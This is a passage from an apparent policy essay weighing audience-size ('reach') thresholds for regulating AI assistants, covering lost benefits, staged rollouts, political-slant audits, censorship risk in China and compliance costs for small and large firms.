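It makes more sense to keep a capability threshold for persuasion that applies to audiences of any size, and never to relax safeguards for a small audience chosen for its power. Rules against particular acts can cover the remaining risks. For example, impersonating a president to keep people from voting is wrong however many people hear it.

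This objection rules out replacing capability with reach, and it seriously weakens the case for the score. It doesn't apply to a separate regime, because that would leave the capability tiers in place.

### What people would lose

Wide use also spreads benefits. Caputo and colleagues think that companies and regulators should consider what people lose when a system isn't released, but they don't yet see a good way to compare this with the risks. A reduction in loneliness, for example, is hard to measure and even harder to compare with deaths in a terrorist attack. They recommend focusing on harm until the measurements improve.

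Limiting an assistant's number of users would also limit its benefits, which often grow with its audience just as its harms do. Simon and Altay cite experiments in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories and concern about the HPV vaccine. They also suggest that AI could bring good political information to first-time voters, rural areas and people who speak minority languages. A limit on users would deny those people help in order to protect them from a slant that might be small.

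Safeguards that don't shrink the audience are a better choice. A bias audit, for example, can improve the answers for everyone. Staged rollouts make people in the last group wait longer for improvements, which could matter if an update fixed dangerous medical advice. Companies should be able to skip the stages when they correct a serious fault or restore an earlier version. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o for everyone in 2025, and a rule that stretched this to two weeks would have prolonged the harm.

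### Lawful speech and large firms

Under any rule about influence, someone has to decide what counts as a harmful slant. Calvet-Bademunt recalls that a vice president of the European Commission compared AI deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb". Laws written out of such alarm could easily restrict satire, campaigning and unpopular opinions along with fraud. A government that could require changes to a popular assistant's answers would also gain a powerful way to influence its citizens.

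This is a practical concern in China. Sheehan and Singer write that the main purpose of its binding AI regulations so far has been to control politically sensitive content. Censors in such a system could use user thresholds to decide which services to watch most closely.

A reach tier would be safer if it required companies to measure and disclose their assistants' political slant but didn't let officials dictate the answers. Several independent auditors with published methods could disagree openly about what is neutral. An assistant with a declared political viewpoint could remain legal as long as its users knew about it. Companies might still make their assistants refuse political questions to avoid a bad audit, even though no law required them to, and users would lose useful information. Auditors could discourage this by counting refusals too.

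Large companies could also gain from the rules. If an audit costs $2 million a year, a company with 150 million users pays just over a cent per user, while a company with 1 million users pays $2. A high threshold protects small companies from that cost, so reach tiers could burden newcomers less than rules that apply from the first day. Röttger and colleagues base their threshold on users instead of revenue or staff because small providers can serve many people.

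A single high threshold would still create a sharp jump in costs. A company with 9.9 million users might stop accepting new ones, or sell itself to a larger rival that already had a compliance department. Duties that grew in steps would make the jump smaller. For example, a company might run a basic bias test at 1 million users, add staged rollouts at 10 million and pay for independent audits only at 50 million. China's threshold of 100,000 monthly users is so low that it could burden a start-up long before its product had much influence on society, though a virtual companion can harm a lonely person however few users it has.
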